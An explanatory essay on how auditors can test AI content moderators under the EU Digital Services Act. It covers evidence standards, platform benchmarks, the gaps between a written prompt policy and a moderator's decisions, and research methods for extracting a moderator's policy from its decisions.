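For an AI moderator, the two recitals probably differ less than they appear to. Under Article 10(4), reasonable doubts can arise from the auditor's own skepticism, from outside indications such as reports from the European Board for Digital Services, or from events during the audit. An auditor who knows that language models can depart from their written instructions, and that classifiers have none, would need a good explanation for having no doubts about an untested summary. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, adds that the regulation's requirement to test after reasonable doubts is only a minimum, and that auditors may also test without such doubts.

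Under Article 10(6), the auditor must also assess whether the information the law requires a platform to report publicly is free from errors or omissions that would make it misleading. If Tavla copies line 5 into its transparency report, the missing condition about the first sentence becomes a problem there too.

Under Article 12, the auditor chooses the sample's size and the sampling method without interference from the platform, and justifies both in its report. The sample must represent the whole audited period and take account of changes to the service, features of the algorithm and, where appropriate, groups such as minors and minorities. If Tavla's staff pick 300 decisions because they illustrate the five lines, the auditor may read them to understand the rules but can't use them to estimate how often the moderator follows those rules. A proper sample would include posts from before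 and after the change of model in June, and enough posts in each smaller language to support conclusions about that language.

The regulation has more specific methods for the risk duties. Under Article 13, the auditor examines how the platform identified each risk, how it judged probability and severity, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. If Tavla's risk assessment relied on the five lines alone, the auditor could object that nobody had asked the speakers of the smaller language what they meant by "goat". Under Article 14, the auditor compares how the platform dealt with a risk before and after a measure, and judges whether the measure is reasonable, proportionate and effective. Two dated summaries are a useful start, but the auditor must also test the controls Tavla uses to monitor the measure. Both articles repeat the rule about reasonable doubts for tests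 of algorithms.

### A claim, a control or a test result

The same five lines can play very different roles in an audit.

Behavioral summaries that Tavla's policy staff write and send to the auditor are claims the auditor has to check. The IAASB considers written statements from a company's managers necessary evidence, but never sufficient on their own. It also says that evidence from outside the company is usually more reliable than evidence from inside, as are direct observations compared with inferences, and documents compared with oral accounts. By these rules of thumb, Tavla's summaries are stronger evidence than an engineer's spoken recollection but weaker than the auditor's own experiment.

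A platform's explanations need checking. Solarova and colleagues cite a case in which TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. If an auditor judged the system by such explanations, the reasoning would be circular. The example concerns recommendations, but a moderation summary can be wrong in the same way.

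A platform's own summary can still be enough to answer some questions. If the question is whether Tavla's terms contain clear rules on harassment, the auditor has to judge the text itself. If the summary is the exact prompt, the auditor can establish what instructions the model received by comparing the summary with what the live system sends to the model. Neither check establishes what the model did with those instructions, so a platform-written summary cannot by itself support a conclusion about the moderator's behavior.

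A summary becomes an internal control when Tavla uses it to monitor its moderator. Suppose every Monday, staff take 500 of the past week's decisions, apply the summary's five lines by hand and count the mismatches. If there are more than 15, an engineer investigates. Article 2(14) covers this sort of routine, and the auditor must test it. The auditor could check that staff did the comparison every week, repeat some of it, and insert a few decisions that plainly contradict the summary to see whether staff notice.

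A summary is a control only if someone compares it with the moderator's decisions. If the routine works, control risk falls and the auditor can do less testing elsewhere. The weekly counts also cover the whole year, which a single document does not. But the routine measures agreement with the summary, not with the law, so a moderator that followed the summary's line about "goat" would pass every week. The control is therefore useful supporting evidence, but the auditor still has to analyze each duty separately.

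The strongest evidence is a policy that the auditor extracts by drawing its own sample of decisions, inferring the rules behind them and checking those rules against further decisions. This procedure is a test under Article 2(17), and it closely fits one of the purposes in recital 30, which is to gather information that the platform "has not previously documented". The auditor must attach the documentation and results to its report, so the Commission can examine how the auditor reached those results. If the sample is sound and fidelity is high, the policy can support a conclusion on whether the moderator follows Tavla's terms, but it cannot show that the terms are proportionate or that the decisions are right.

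How the auditor can treat the result depends on who does the extracting. Even if Tavla's data scientists used the same method and software, the result would still be Tavla's claim until the auditor had repeated enough of the work. Academic researchers' work falls somewhere in between. When auditing the risk duties, the auditor may consider published research by vetted researchers, but the IAASB cautions that an outside source is not reliable if it lacks knowledge or objectivity.

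### What ISAE 3000 adds

The regulation does not require auditors to use ISAE 3000, although some of the large firms told the Commission they preferred existing standards. Solarova and colleagues describe five techniques that auditors take from this tradition: inspection, observation, inquiry, confirmation and re-performance. ISAE 3000 also lists recalculation and analytical procedures.

| Technique | What an auditor could do with Tavla's summary | What else the auditor would need |
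|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Read the five lines and compare them with the terms | The live prompt, to check that it matches |
| Observation | Very little, since a text does nothing to watch | A view of the moderator or the Monday check in progress |
| Inquiry | Ask staff what happens when lines 3 and 5 conflict | Evidence that their answers are correct |
| Confirmation | Ask outside reviewers whether they work from the same rules | Contact with those reviewers |
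| Re-performance | Apply the five lines to past posts and compare the results with the moderator's decisions | The posts and the decisions |
| Recalculation | Recompute the mismatch rate that Tavla reports | The underlying counts |
| Analytical procedures | Check whether removals fell after Tavla narrowed line 4 | Monthly figures for that line |

Inspection is the only technique for which the summary and public documents could be enough. Re-performance is more valuable, and a readable summary helps most there because nobody can apply a classifier's weights by hand. But two auditors may disagree on whether a sarcastic compliment is an insult under line 2, so a mismatch between an auditor's decision and the moderator's can mean that the line is vague rather than that the moderator did not follow it.

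Solarova and colleagues mainly criticize these techniques for checking a system at one moment. An invoice control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a new prompt can change a moderator overnight. The IAASB accepts that assurance is harder to obtain about a period than about a point in time. For Tavla, re-performance on a single day in November would provide little evidence about March.

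Many audit firms will also need outside experts to test a language model. ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to evaluate an expert's competence, objectivity and work. The IAASB (2026) has amended its standards on using outside experts, and the changes apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### Can a platform choose its own benchmark?

Words such as "diligent", "objective" and "proportionate" are hard to test until someone defines them more precisely. Suppose Tavla proposes a benchmark under which its moderator enforces the terms objectively if at least 95% of its decisions match the five lines. The auditor then has to decide whether to adopt this benchmark as an audit criterion, the standard for assessing compliance.

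Several passages of the regulation favor Tavla. Article 10(2)(a) requires the auditor to define its criteria "on the basis of" information that includes the platform's benchmarks, and recitals 12 and 22 repeat the idea. Recital 16 goes further, saying that the conclusion should be "positive with comments" if the platform complies according to its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them. Audit firms also told the Commission that setting criteria themselves, without benchmarks from platforms or third parties, would make results hard to compare and might compromise their independence. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* defends the use of platforms' definitions as an important way to clarify expectations.

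Holznagel rejects this reading. Article 37(1) of the DSA requires an audit of compliance with the DSA, so in his view the law is the criterion and the auditor has to interpret it. Otherwise the auditor would assess only whether a platform complies with its own interpretation. He reads Article 10(2)(a) as calling for compatible metrics, not agreement on what the duties mean. Other parts of the regulation support his view. Recital 22 requires the auditor to develop its methods without influence from the platform, and Article 8 lets the auditor comment on the benchmarks, which would make little sense if the auditor had to accept them.

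Recital 16 is the hardest passage to reconcile with Holznagel's view, but it is not binding. It can also cover cases in which the auditor agrees that the platform complies and only suggests a better benchmark. ISAE 3000 suggests a compromise. It requires criteria to be neutral and complete and rules out vague expectations, so an auditor needs something more definite than "objective". But criteria designed for a particular audit are unsuitable if they produce misleading results.

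On this view, an auditor can accept a platform's benchmark when the law leaves a quantity open, such as how many hours count as "timely", and the auditor can defend the number as a reasonable reading of the law. Tavla's 95% benchmark differs because it uses the summary as the standard for judging the moderator it describes, so Tavla could meet the benchmark by adding the moderator's worst habits to the summary.

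The Commission could settle the dispute by rewriting Article 10(2)(a), but has not. The consolidated version of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) lists only one correction. The Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) adds the word "assessing" to Article 14 and does not change the rules on evidence and criteria. When it adopted the regulation, the Commission mentioned further rules and voluntary standards as possible next steps, and Holznagel proposes much the same. It is unclear whether the Commission is preparing either. A standard could, for example, specify how closely a summary must match a moderator's decisions before an auditor may rely on it.

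## Does a written policy describe what an AI moderator does?

A moderator can depart from its written policy in several ways that the text does not show, although there is some evidence for treating the policy as a summary of what the moderator does. Tavla's language model receives the five lines with every post, so an auditor might argue that the prompt is already the summary and that nobody needs to infer one from thousands of decisions.

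### The case for the shortcut

A policy in a prompt is short and readable, and Tavla can store each version with its date. The policy also affects decisions directly. If Tavla edits line 4 on Monday, the moderator should treat calls to contact someone differently on Tuesday.

Experiments confirm that a policy's text affects what an AI moderator flags. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labeled them by hand under Bluesky's rules. They gave models different versions of the policy, from one-sentence definitions to a full text with reasons, detailed rules and exceptions. The detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that the models flagged. They also raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by up to 25%.

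The best argument that a written policy describes what an AI moderator does is CoPE, a small model trained to follow whatever policy it receives. Its developers, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025), labeled the same posts under many conflicting policies, some strict and some permissive. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would fail this training, since the right answer changed with the policy. On posts and policies left out of training, CoPE reached an F1 of 91% for hate speech, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, a much larger general model from OpenAI.

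CoPE's success depends on policies clear enough for independent readers to agree almost completely on the answers, a condition that Tavla would struggle to meet. The developers used only such policies and left out criteria that require a guess about the author's intentions. Tavla's line 5 keeps posts that quote abuse "in order to report or condemn it", which requires such a guess. Among the areas for which the developers give scores, CoPE did worst on harassment, with an F1 of 73%, and they tested it only in US English. A model can follow a text closely if the text is very precise and the model is trained to follow it, but an auditor can't assume either.

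### One post, three gaps

Suppose Ela writes on Tavla: "This came from 070 555 0142 last night: 'Keep talking and I'll break your jaw.' I've gone to the police."

In the first case, Ela has blacked out the number. Line 5 clearly covers her post, because she quotes a threat to report it. But Tavla's moderator keeps quoted abuse only when the author condemns it in the first sentence, and Ela's first sentence contains little except the threat. The moderator misreads the rule and removes the post under line 1.

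With the number visible, her post also falls under line 3, and Tavla still has no rule for which line takes precedence. The policy is too vague to settle whether the post should stay up, so neither choice would show that the model violated it.

Now suppose that Tavla gives line 5 priority and the model would correctly answer "keep". Another part of the pipeline can still remove Ela's post. An older classifier with a cut-off of 0.9 may give it a score of 0.93 for violent threats and remove it before the language model receives it. Or a human reviewer using last year's instructions may take it down after a complaint.

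Ela sees the same removal each time, but the difference matters to Tavla because making line 5 clearer would not fix the old classifier, and improving the model would not resolve a conflict that Tavla's staff have left open.

### When the model misreads the rule

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a clause is to change the clause and keep the content the same. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 265 images. It paired each image with between seven and eight policies on average, and nearly every image was acceptable under some and forbidden under others. For example, a medical policy might allow a nude image that a family policy forbids. For each pair of conflicting policies, a model got credit only if it answered correctly under both, so a model that ignored the policy would score zero.

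GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a model built for safety screening, had an F1 of 59% on this test but a pair score of only 3%. It recognized risky images but gave much the same answer whatever the policy. GPT-5.4 had a pair score of 46% and Gemini 3 Flash 51%. People who took the test got 89% of the answers right, so the policies were clear enough.

Song and colleagues also trained their own model on matched examples in which one policy allows an image and another blocks it. Training raised the model's pair score from 5% to 72%. As with CoPE, this suggests that putting a policy in the prompt is not enough, and that developers have to train a model to follow the text.

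Ordinary test scores can hide this weakness because many standard tests for moderation models merge several criteria into one label, such as "unsafe". In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four models to apply three of these criteria, one at a time, to the same texts: whether the wording is offensive, whether the author means harm, and whether the text contains usable instructions for causing harm.

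On a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, the models were 90–94% accurate with the merged labels. But where the criteria for intent and instructions called for different answers, the models got both right only 6–17% of the time. For example, Llama 3.1 flagged "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" under both criteria, although the text contains no instructions. The models were also too quick to flag jokes and quotations that contained offensive words, a mistake that would get Ela's post removed.

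The labels treated as correct in this experiment came from another language model's ratings and a set of fixed formulas. Five people checked 200 examples, including many where the criteria conflict, and their majority view matched 82–98% of the labels, depending on the criterion. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the drop is so large that labeling errors probably don't explain most of it.

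A rule with an exception, such as line 5, is harder still. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the public policies of platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 small rules and records 92 relations between them. For instance, an exception may override a ban, or one rule may shift the threshold at which another applies. Ten models were tested on these rules and 2,166 cases that combined an image with text. The table compares the best model on each task with the average of two human experts, who worked on a subset of the cases.

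| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which rules a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules affect one another | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Recognize whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide the same case correctly in every context | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first three rows are average F1 scores, and the last is a percentage of cases. The last row is the most relevant to a moderator because it concerns actual decisions. A model might apply two rules properly even if it fails to name the relation between them. For the last row, it had to judge the same image and text for different audiences and purposes, such as children or medical education, and get every answer right.

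Lu and colleagues also tried giving the models an explicit list of the rules and their relations. On the third task, this changed scores by −3.8 to +5.5 points. A longer, better-organized prompt might therefore impress an auditor without making the moderator follow it much more closely. *SafePyramid* (2026) found a similar weakness in safety models that accept custom policies. These models were competitive on simple rules, but their performance fell sharply when rules depended on one another.

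Some of these failures may come from errors in the tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of nine benchmarks for policy-based decisions, found answers that the supplied policy supported but the benchmark marked as wrong. It does not estimate how common such errors are. Developers have also replaced many of the models in these experiments with newer ones, which may do better. An auditor should therefore test the platform's own model on the platform's rules rather than rely on an error rate from any of these papers.

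### When the rule does not settle the answer

Some of the best measurements of vagueness in written rules come from Reddit. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work there, had a language model check 37,286 moderation decisions from the forum r/AskReddit. For each one, the model judged whether the forum's rules could also have justified the opposite decision. Given only the rules' headings, it answered yes in 18.2% of cases. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text, with exceptions and worked examples, reduced it to 7.4%.

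For removals alone, the share fell from 32.0% with headings to 10.2% with short descriptions, and the full text brought no further improvement. Tavla's five lines are closer to the short descriptions than to the full text. The moderators of r/AskReddit have refined their rules for more than a decade, so a younger platform would probably do worse.

Vagueness affects how an auditor should count errors. In another Reddit sample, a moderation model disagreed with human moderators 6,760 times, and the checking model judged that the written rules supported the moderation model's decision in 81% of those cases. An auditor who treated every disagreement as a misreading would greatly overstate how often the model broke the rules. But the human moderators may have been enforcing an unwritten norm that the forum's users understood. These figures are rough, because a language model made all the judgments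 and the comparison with people's ratings covered only 30 cases.

An auditor might try to settle doubtful cases by asking the model which rule it applied. Majumdar and colleagues had two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, quote the policy passages behind their decisions. Each model quoted only about half of the policy's 177 rules. This does not prove that the models ignored the rest, since the test posts can't have raised all of them.

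The disagreements between the two models are more revealing. Faced with a crude post about Christ, Gemma 4 classified it as intolerance and Qwen 3.5 as rudeness. One of the two researchers who reviewed the case accepted both answers, along with the passages behind them, while the other preferred Gemma 4's. Across all the disagreements, the reviewers' agreement on which model had the better supporting passages was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fitting quotation can show that the policy permits a decision, but the policy may permit the opposite decision too. (Whether the quoted rule really caused the decision is a separate problem.)

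Human moderators fill gaps in written rules by remembering past cases, and software can do something similar. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested Jev and Laya, two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. The models decided whether a post broke a rule and, if so, which one. They were first given only the complete written rules, and then also the five most similar past posts and the decisions on them.

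These precedents raised Jev's share of exactly correct answers from 53% to 65% in six large Reddit communities, from 48% to 54% on a broader Reddit test, and from 29% to 52% on Facebook's hate speech policy. If the written rules had determined every answer and Jev had read them correctly, the precedents would have added nothing. Laya hardly changed on the Reddit tests and remained poor on Facebook's policy, so precedents don't help every model.

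If Tavla adds precedents to its prompts, they become part of the moderator's instructions, and the five lines alone are no longer a complete documented policy. The precedents may differ from post to post, and they can carry old inconsistencies into new decisions. They can also account for much of the performance that an auditor might attribute to the written rules. In the Bluesky experiment, the best model did almost as well with one-sentence definitions and past examples (F1 of 0.59) as with the full policy (0.60).

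Clearer rules would not fully solve Tavla's problem, as reclaimed slurs show. These are insults that the targeted group now uses among its own members with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) ran 300 posts containing slurs through four moderation systems and four general models, and compared the results with the judgments of community members. Agreement was generally low and often no better than chance, and it was worst for a slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people. A fair reading of that definition would exclude reclaimed uses, but the model often flagged them.

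Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompts. Some models improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse. The models' explanations changed more consistently than their decisions, using words from the definitions to support either answer. Adding a sentence that exempted reclaimed language made another system, ShieldGemma, more lenient toward hostile uses as well, so someone who read only that sentence would misunderstand how it changed the system's behavior.

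The sample is small, and the models are fairly old. Some of the systems don't classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang had to translate those systems' safety flags into those terms. Still, the results are a warning against accepting a new clause as proof that a platform has fixed a problem.

### When another part of the pipeline decides

Much of Bluesky's moderation happens outside its written policy. Its community guidelines are in ordinary language, but for images, Hive's commercial classifier returns scores for 128 classes, and Bluesky's software compares some of these scores with fixed cut-offs. A self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers a self-harm label. Majumdar and colleagues point out that an obvious violation with a score of 0.95 can go unlabeled. People assign the labels for threats, intolerance and rudeness, using rules that Bluesky has not published.

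Bluesky's guidelines would be a poor way to predict which posts it labels. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, every post its system flagged broke the rules, but the system caught only 12% of the violations, a figure based on fewer than 30 violations. Majumdar and colleagues also examined 1,000 unlabeled posts that closely resembled labeled ones and judged that about 35% of them broke the rules. Because they chose these posts as likely misses, the rate for the whole platform must be far lower.

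Replacing the classifier with a language model would not remove this gap. Some language-model systems also return scores, so the platform still has to choose a cut-off. The software may also have to combine several answers. In experiments with past examples, Majumdar and colleagues had to query the open models three times per post, once each for sexual, graphic and hostile content. If more than one query returned a violation, the post's label was determined by a fixed ranking that would not appear in any policy text.

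Suppose Tavla removes 1,000 posts for harassment in a day. The old classifier removes 400 before they reach the language model, the language model removes 550, and human reviewers remove 50 after complaints. Even if the model applies the five lines in its prompt perfectly, those lines directly determine only 550 removals. The other 450 may or may not be consistent with the lines, and the prompt contains no information about them.

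### What the text can prove on its own

If Tavla keeps dated logs of the complete prompt, its documented policy is good evidence of what it instructed the model to do and when. Suppose Tavla states in its risk assessment that it narrowed line 4 in March to protect appeals to public officials. Without examining any moderation decisions, an auditor could use the logs to confirm this or to find that the new wording reached the model only in November.

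The logs have to contain everything the model received, including any precedents, and they should identify the model, because the same text can have quite different effects in different models. When both models had Bluesky's full policy, 55% of the random posts that Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged broke the rules, compared with 31% of those that GPT-5.6 Terra flagged.

A written policy can be stronger evidence against a platform than in its favor. If Tavla had used its prompt to make the model remove criticism of advertisers that its terms allowed, the auditor would have a serious finding before testing any posts. A prompt that matches the terms is much weaker evidence of compliance, because it does not show that the moderator followed it.

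Ela's post was removed even though the number was blacked out and line 5 plainly allowed it. Nobody could have learned of the removal from reading line 5. The auditor would need the decision on her post, a record of which part of the pipeline made it, and enough similar posts to tell whether hers was an isolated mistake.

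## How is a policy extracted from a moderator's decisions?

An analyst who wants to extract a policy can go about it in four main ways.

| Method | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a surrogate model | Thousands of posts with the moderator's decisions | A decision tree, rule list or score table | Collecting the decisions | Mistakes words that often accompany violations for the rule itself |
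| Have a language model write rules | Dozens to thousands of decisions | A short list of rules in plain language | Checking every candidate rule against every post | Rules so vague that two readers apply them differently |
| Run paired tests | A way to submit new posts | The features that flip a decision | Writing and submitting the pairs | Misses features that nobody thought to change |
| Ask the moderator | A moderator that can answer questions | Its own account of its policy | A few prompts | A convincing account that does not match its decisions |

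Much of the published work applies these methods to decisions that people made. Two of the most detailed studies cover removals by Reddit's moderators and tweets that Twitter blocked in particular countries. Researchers at IBM have extracted rules from two AI moderation models, though only on test data. Another team has worked out some of what triggers Twitch's automated chat filter. No published study appears to have extracted a full policy from an AI moderator in use on a large platform.

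### Fit a simple model to the decisions

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that imitates a complex one. Suppose an analyst wants to build one for Tavla's moderator. She sends it 10,000 posts, and it removes 1,000 of them. She describes each post by features that software can check, such as whether it contains a phone number, a threat or a quotation. A program searches for the yes-or-no question that best separates the removed posts from the rest. If the moderator removed 140 of the 150 posts with a phone number, "Does it contain a phone number?" is a good first question. The program repeats the search within each group until further questions barely improve the separation.

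The result is a decision tree, a branching set of questions about a post that a person can read from top to bottom. A rule list puts such questions in a fixed order, and a score table gives each word or phrase a number for how strongly it points to removal. The analyst then checks the result on posts she kept out of the fitting. Her choice of features limits what she can find. If she didn't record where in a post the author condemns the abuse, no tree can include the moderator's condition that the condemnation appear in the first sentence.

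In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) built score tables for 97 Reddit forums. The removed comments came from an earlier project, which recorded comments as users posted them between May 2016 and March 2017 and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. It identified about 2.8 million removed comments. Kim and colleagues added comments that had stayed up, so that removals made up half of the examples. The median forum had about 18,000 training examples.

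An ordinary classifier gives a whole comment one score, so it doesn't show which words mattered. Kim and colleagues cut each training comment at random into two pieces and trained the model to score the pieces separately, so that the two scores together gave the right answer. Because some pieces were very short, the model can also score a phrase on its own. They trained one model per forum, which took less than two hours on a single graphics processor, and had the models score the same long list of phrases. In r/politics, "Russian" scored 0.96 out of 1, against an average of 0.56, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies.

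On new comments, these models had an average F1 of 0.80, almost the same as the 0.81 of BERT, a standard neural classifier that people can't interpret. The version limited to three words at a time is the closest to a table that an auditor could read, but its F1 was only 0.69. ChatGPT reached 0.70 when given only the forum's name, and 0.68 when also given the forum's official rules.

Some of the high-scoring phrases pointed to norms that the official rules did not state. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies scored high, and the comments behind these scores often criticized game companies. Place names such as "San Francisco" and "Utah" also scored high there, which suggests the moderators were unusually strict about off-topic posts. In many forums, the word "mod", short for moderator, was enough for a high score.

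The scores for "mod" also show how a surrogate can go wrong. Kim and colleagues had chatbots write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticizing anyone, and 16 of the 60 models they tested flagged all 50. The moderators may have disliked any mention of themselves, or the models may have learned a shortcut from comments that were mostly complaints. In 34% of the forums, moderators had removed more than 80% of the comments in the data that contained the word. But removals made up half of the comments in the data, compared with about 5% on Reddit. At Reddit's rate, a removal rate of 80% would fall to about 17%, which is still high but far from a ban. The comments that stayed up also came only from October and November 2016, so a phrase that was popular in other months could score high for that reason alone.

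In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct decisions to block tweets in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. Twitter usually blocks a post in a single country after a legal demand, so these decisions partly reflect what governments wanted. The data covered English-language tweets from 2011 to 2020, and the number of blocked tweets ranged from 4,669 for Russia to 39,447 for Germany. Yadav and colleagues trained seven models to predict where Twitter had blocked each tweet. The best had an F1 of about 93 out of 100, and results were better for France and Germany than for India and Russia, which had far fewer examples. Four larger language models without this training scored 18 to 54.

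A model with an F1 of 93 predicts the decisions very well, but nobody can read it, so it isn't a behavioral summary. To find out what their model relied on, Yadav and colleagues computed Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the words of a post. Many of the words with the most credit referred to events, such as the US Senate hearings on Brett Kavanaugh in the German and French data, or a controversial television series in the Turkish data. These words identify topics but not rules, so someone who knows that the series matters still can't tell which posts about it Turkish users could read. The team also had three language models explain why particular posts might have been blocked, and human raters scored the explanations about 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness. Yadav and colleagues conclude that this censorship is predictable but "largely unexplained".

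### Have a language model write the rules

A language model can propose rules in ordinary language without the analyst supplying a list of features. The best-known method is *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). Constitutional AI trains a language model with a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts from decisions and looks for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce those decisions.

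Findeis and colleagues used pairs of chatbot answers in which a person had chosen the better one. For Tavla, an analyst could instead pair each removed post with a similar one that the moderator kept. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair and the decision, and proposes several principles that could explain it, such as "Remove posts that reveal where someone works."
2. Software groups principles that have similar meanings.
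3. It picks one principle at random from each group, which gets rid of most duplicates.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and records whether it favors the actual decision, favors the opposite or is irrelevant.
5. Software discards principles that do more harm than good or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few.

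The last step needs care in an audit. A broad principle with 60 correct votes and 22 incorrect ones has a net score of 38, so it ranks above a precise principle with 35 correct votes and no errors. The 10% cut-off would also remove Tavla's rule on home addresses if only 4% of the sampled posts contained one, however serious those posts were. An auditor can lower the cut-off, but then needs a larger sample to test the rare rules.

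To check the finished list, Findeis and colleagues gave it to a language model and measured how often the model's choices matched people's choices on new pairs. In one experiment they reversed all the human choices, so that the right principles were roughly the opposite of what a language model normally prefers. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed choices 27% of the time without any principles and 66% of the time with a list extracted from only 65 pairs. Performance dropped in all four settings they tried when the team skipped the testing and filtering in steps 4 and 5, which suggests that a language model's first guesses at the rules need testing before anyone relies on them.

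Testing the candidate principles also takes the most computation. In another experiment, Findeis and colleagues tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, which requires 400,000 votes, though a single prompt can collect several.

Later work tries to improve the candidate principles. A principle based on one pair may fit only that pair, so *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) groups pairs by how the chosen text differs from the rejected one. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) discard weak principles early and have a language model rewrite mediocre ones using examples where they failed.

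Clifford and colleagues also found a more basic problem: a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. They applied the same lists in two ways, by giving a language model the whole list and by applying each principle separately and taking the majority result. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, and on 78% after the rewriting. The results also depended on which model applied the principles. When two different models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on what it favored about 73% of the time, compared with about 81% when the same model judged twice. An auditor who reports how well an extracted policy predicts decisions should therefore name the model that applied it.

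Fixing the order of the rules can reduce this ambiguity. LEDGER, a method from Badhe and Tiwari's *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), checks exceptions before violations and gives every rule a condition under which it does not apply. It learns the rules from 240 to 480 labeled examples and counts how many errors each rule fixes and how many correct decisions it turns into errors. If a rule fixes 30 errors but creates 22 new ones, the net gain is only 8, and a language model rewrites the rule to avoid the new errors.

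Badhe and Tiwari designed LEDGER to improve a moderator, so it learns from labels treated as correct. If an auditor used the moderator's own decisions as the labels, the same bookkeeping could describe the moderator, including its mistakes. However, the counts depend on the model to identify the rule it applied, and it may identify the wrong one.

The study closest to an auditor's task is IBM's *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025), which extracted rules from Granite Guardian and Llama Guard. Developers mainly use these two AI moderators to screen what people ask chatbots and what the chatbots answer. For each decision, a separate language model suggested reasons for and against it. A second tool identified the words that had influenced the decision, and the team dropped any reason that these words did not support.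 For example, when one moderator wrongly flagged a question about how to cut the heads off some fish, the explanation was that it had flagged the phrase about cutting off heads despite the cooking context. Software then merged similar reasons into general rules.

The rules matched 71–98% of Granite Guardian's decisions and 57–97% of Llama Guard's, depending on the test set. A decision tree based on individual words matched only 22–71% of Granite Guardian's decisions, but it matched Llama Guard's about as often as the rules did.

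The rules were much harder for people to use than for software. Gajcin et al. asked 18 colleagues to predict ten decisions using either the rules or the word-based tree. Those given the rules were right 60% of the time and those given the tree 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing. An auditor who wants to apply an extracted policy by hand should first check that people can do so.

### Two rules that fit the same decisions

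A policy can match every decision in a sample and still be wrong. Suppose an analyst collects 400 of Tavla's decisions on posts that quote abuse. The moderator kept all 240 posts in which the author condemns the abuse in the first sentence and then quotes it, as in "This is vile. He wrote: 'I hope you get cancer.'" It removed the other 160, which, like Ela's post, have the quotation in the first sentence and no condemnation there.

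One extracted policy might contain a condemnation rule, under which the moderator keeps quoted abuse if the author condemns it in the first sentence. Another might contain a position rule, under which it keeps quoted abuse if the quotation comes after the first sentence. Both rules fit all 400 decisions, but they disagree about these new posts:

| New post | Condemnation rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|
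| "A man messaged me last night. He wrote: 'I hope you get cancer.' That is vile." | Remove | Keep |
| "It is vile to write 'I hope you get cancer' to a child." | Keep | Remove |

Another 4,000 posts like those in the sample would not show which rule the moderator follows, because the rules give the same result for all of them. The difference still matters to users, because someone who reported abuse in neutral words would keep her post under the position rule, as long as she introduced the abuse first, but would lose it under the condemnation rule.

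Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that different policies can explain the same decisions equally well, a problem statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Clifford and colleagues found that different language models derived different principles from the same data and reproduced the choices about equally well. An extracted policy is therefore a hypothesis about the moderator, and the analyst has to test it on posts that could prove it wrong.

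### Change one feature at a time

A paired test is a direct way to choose between such rules. The analyst takes a post, changes one feature, submits both versions and records whether the decision flips. She repeats this with many posts because a language model may give different answers to the same post, so a single flip could be chance.

For Tavla, she could take 50 posts that condemn the abuse in the first sentence and quote it in the second, and merge the two sentences so that the quotation comes first. If the moderator still keeps 48 of them, the position rule is probably wrong. She could then replace the condemnation in the original 50 with a neutral opening. If the moderator now removes 45, the condemnation matters. But the moderator may be reacting to particular words, such as "vile", so she would also need to try other ways of condemning the abuse.

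An analyst can change a feature of a post and see whether the moderator's decision changes. This is stronger evidence than a pattern in past decisions because she made the change herself. However, she learns only about the features she thought to change, and testing them in combination takes many more versions of the post. With ten features that a post either has or lacks, testing each one separately takes ten changed versions, while covering every combination takes 1,024 versions.

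Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, used a paired test on AutoMod, a machine-learning filter that the streaming platform Twitch provides for live chat. They set up channels that nobody else could see, where software posted messages and recorded which ones got through. They then picked 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and that contained no slurs, and replaced the name of the targeted group in each with a slur for that group. AutoMod blocked all 110 new versions.

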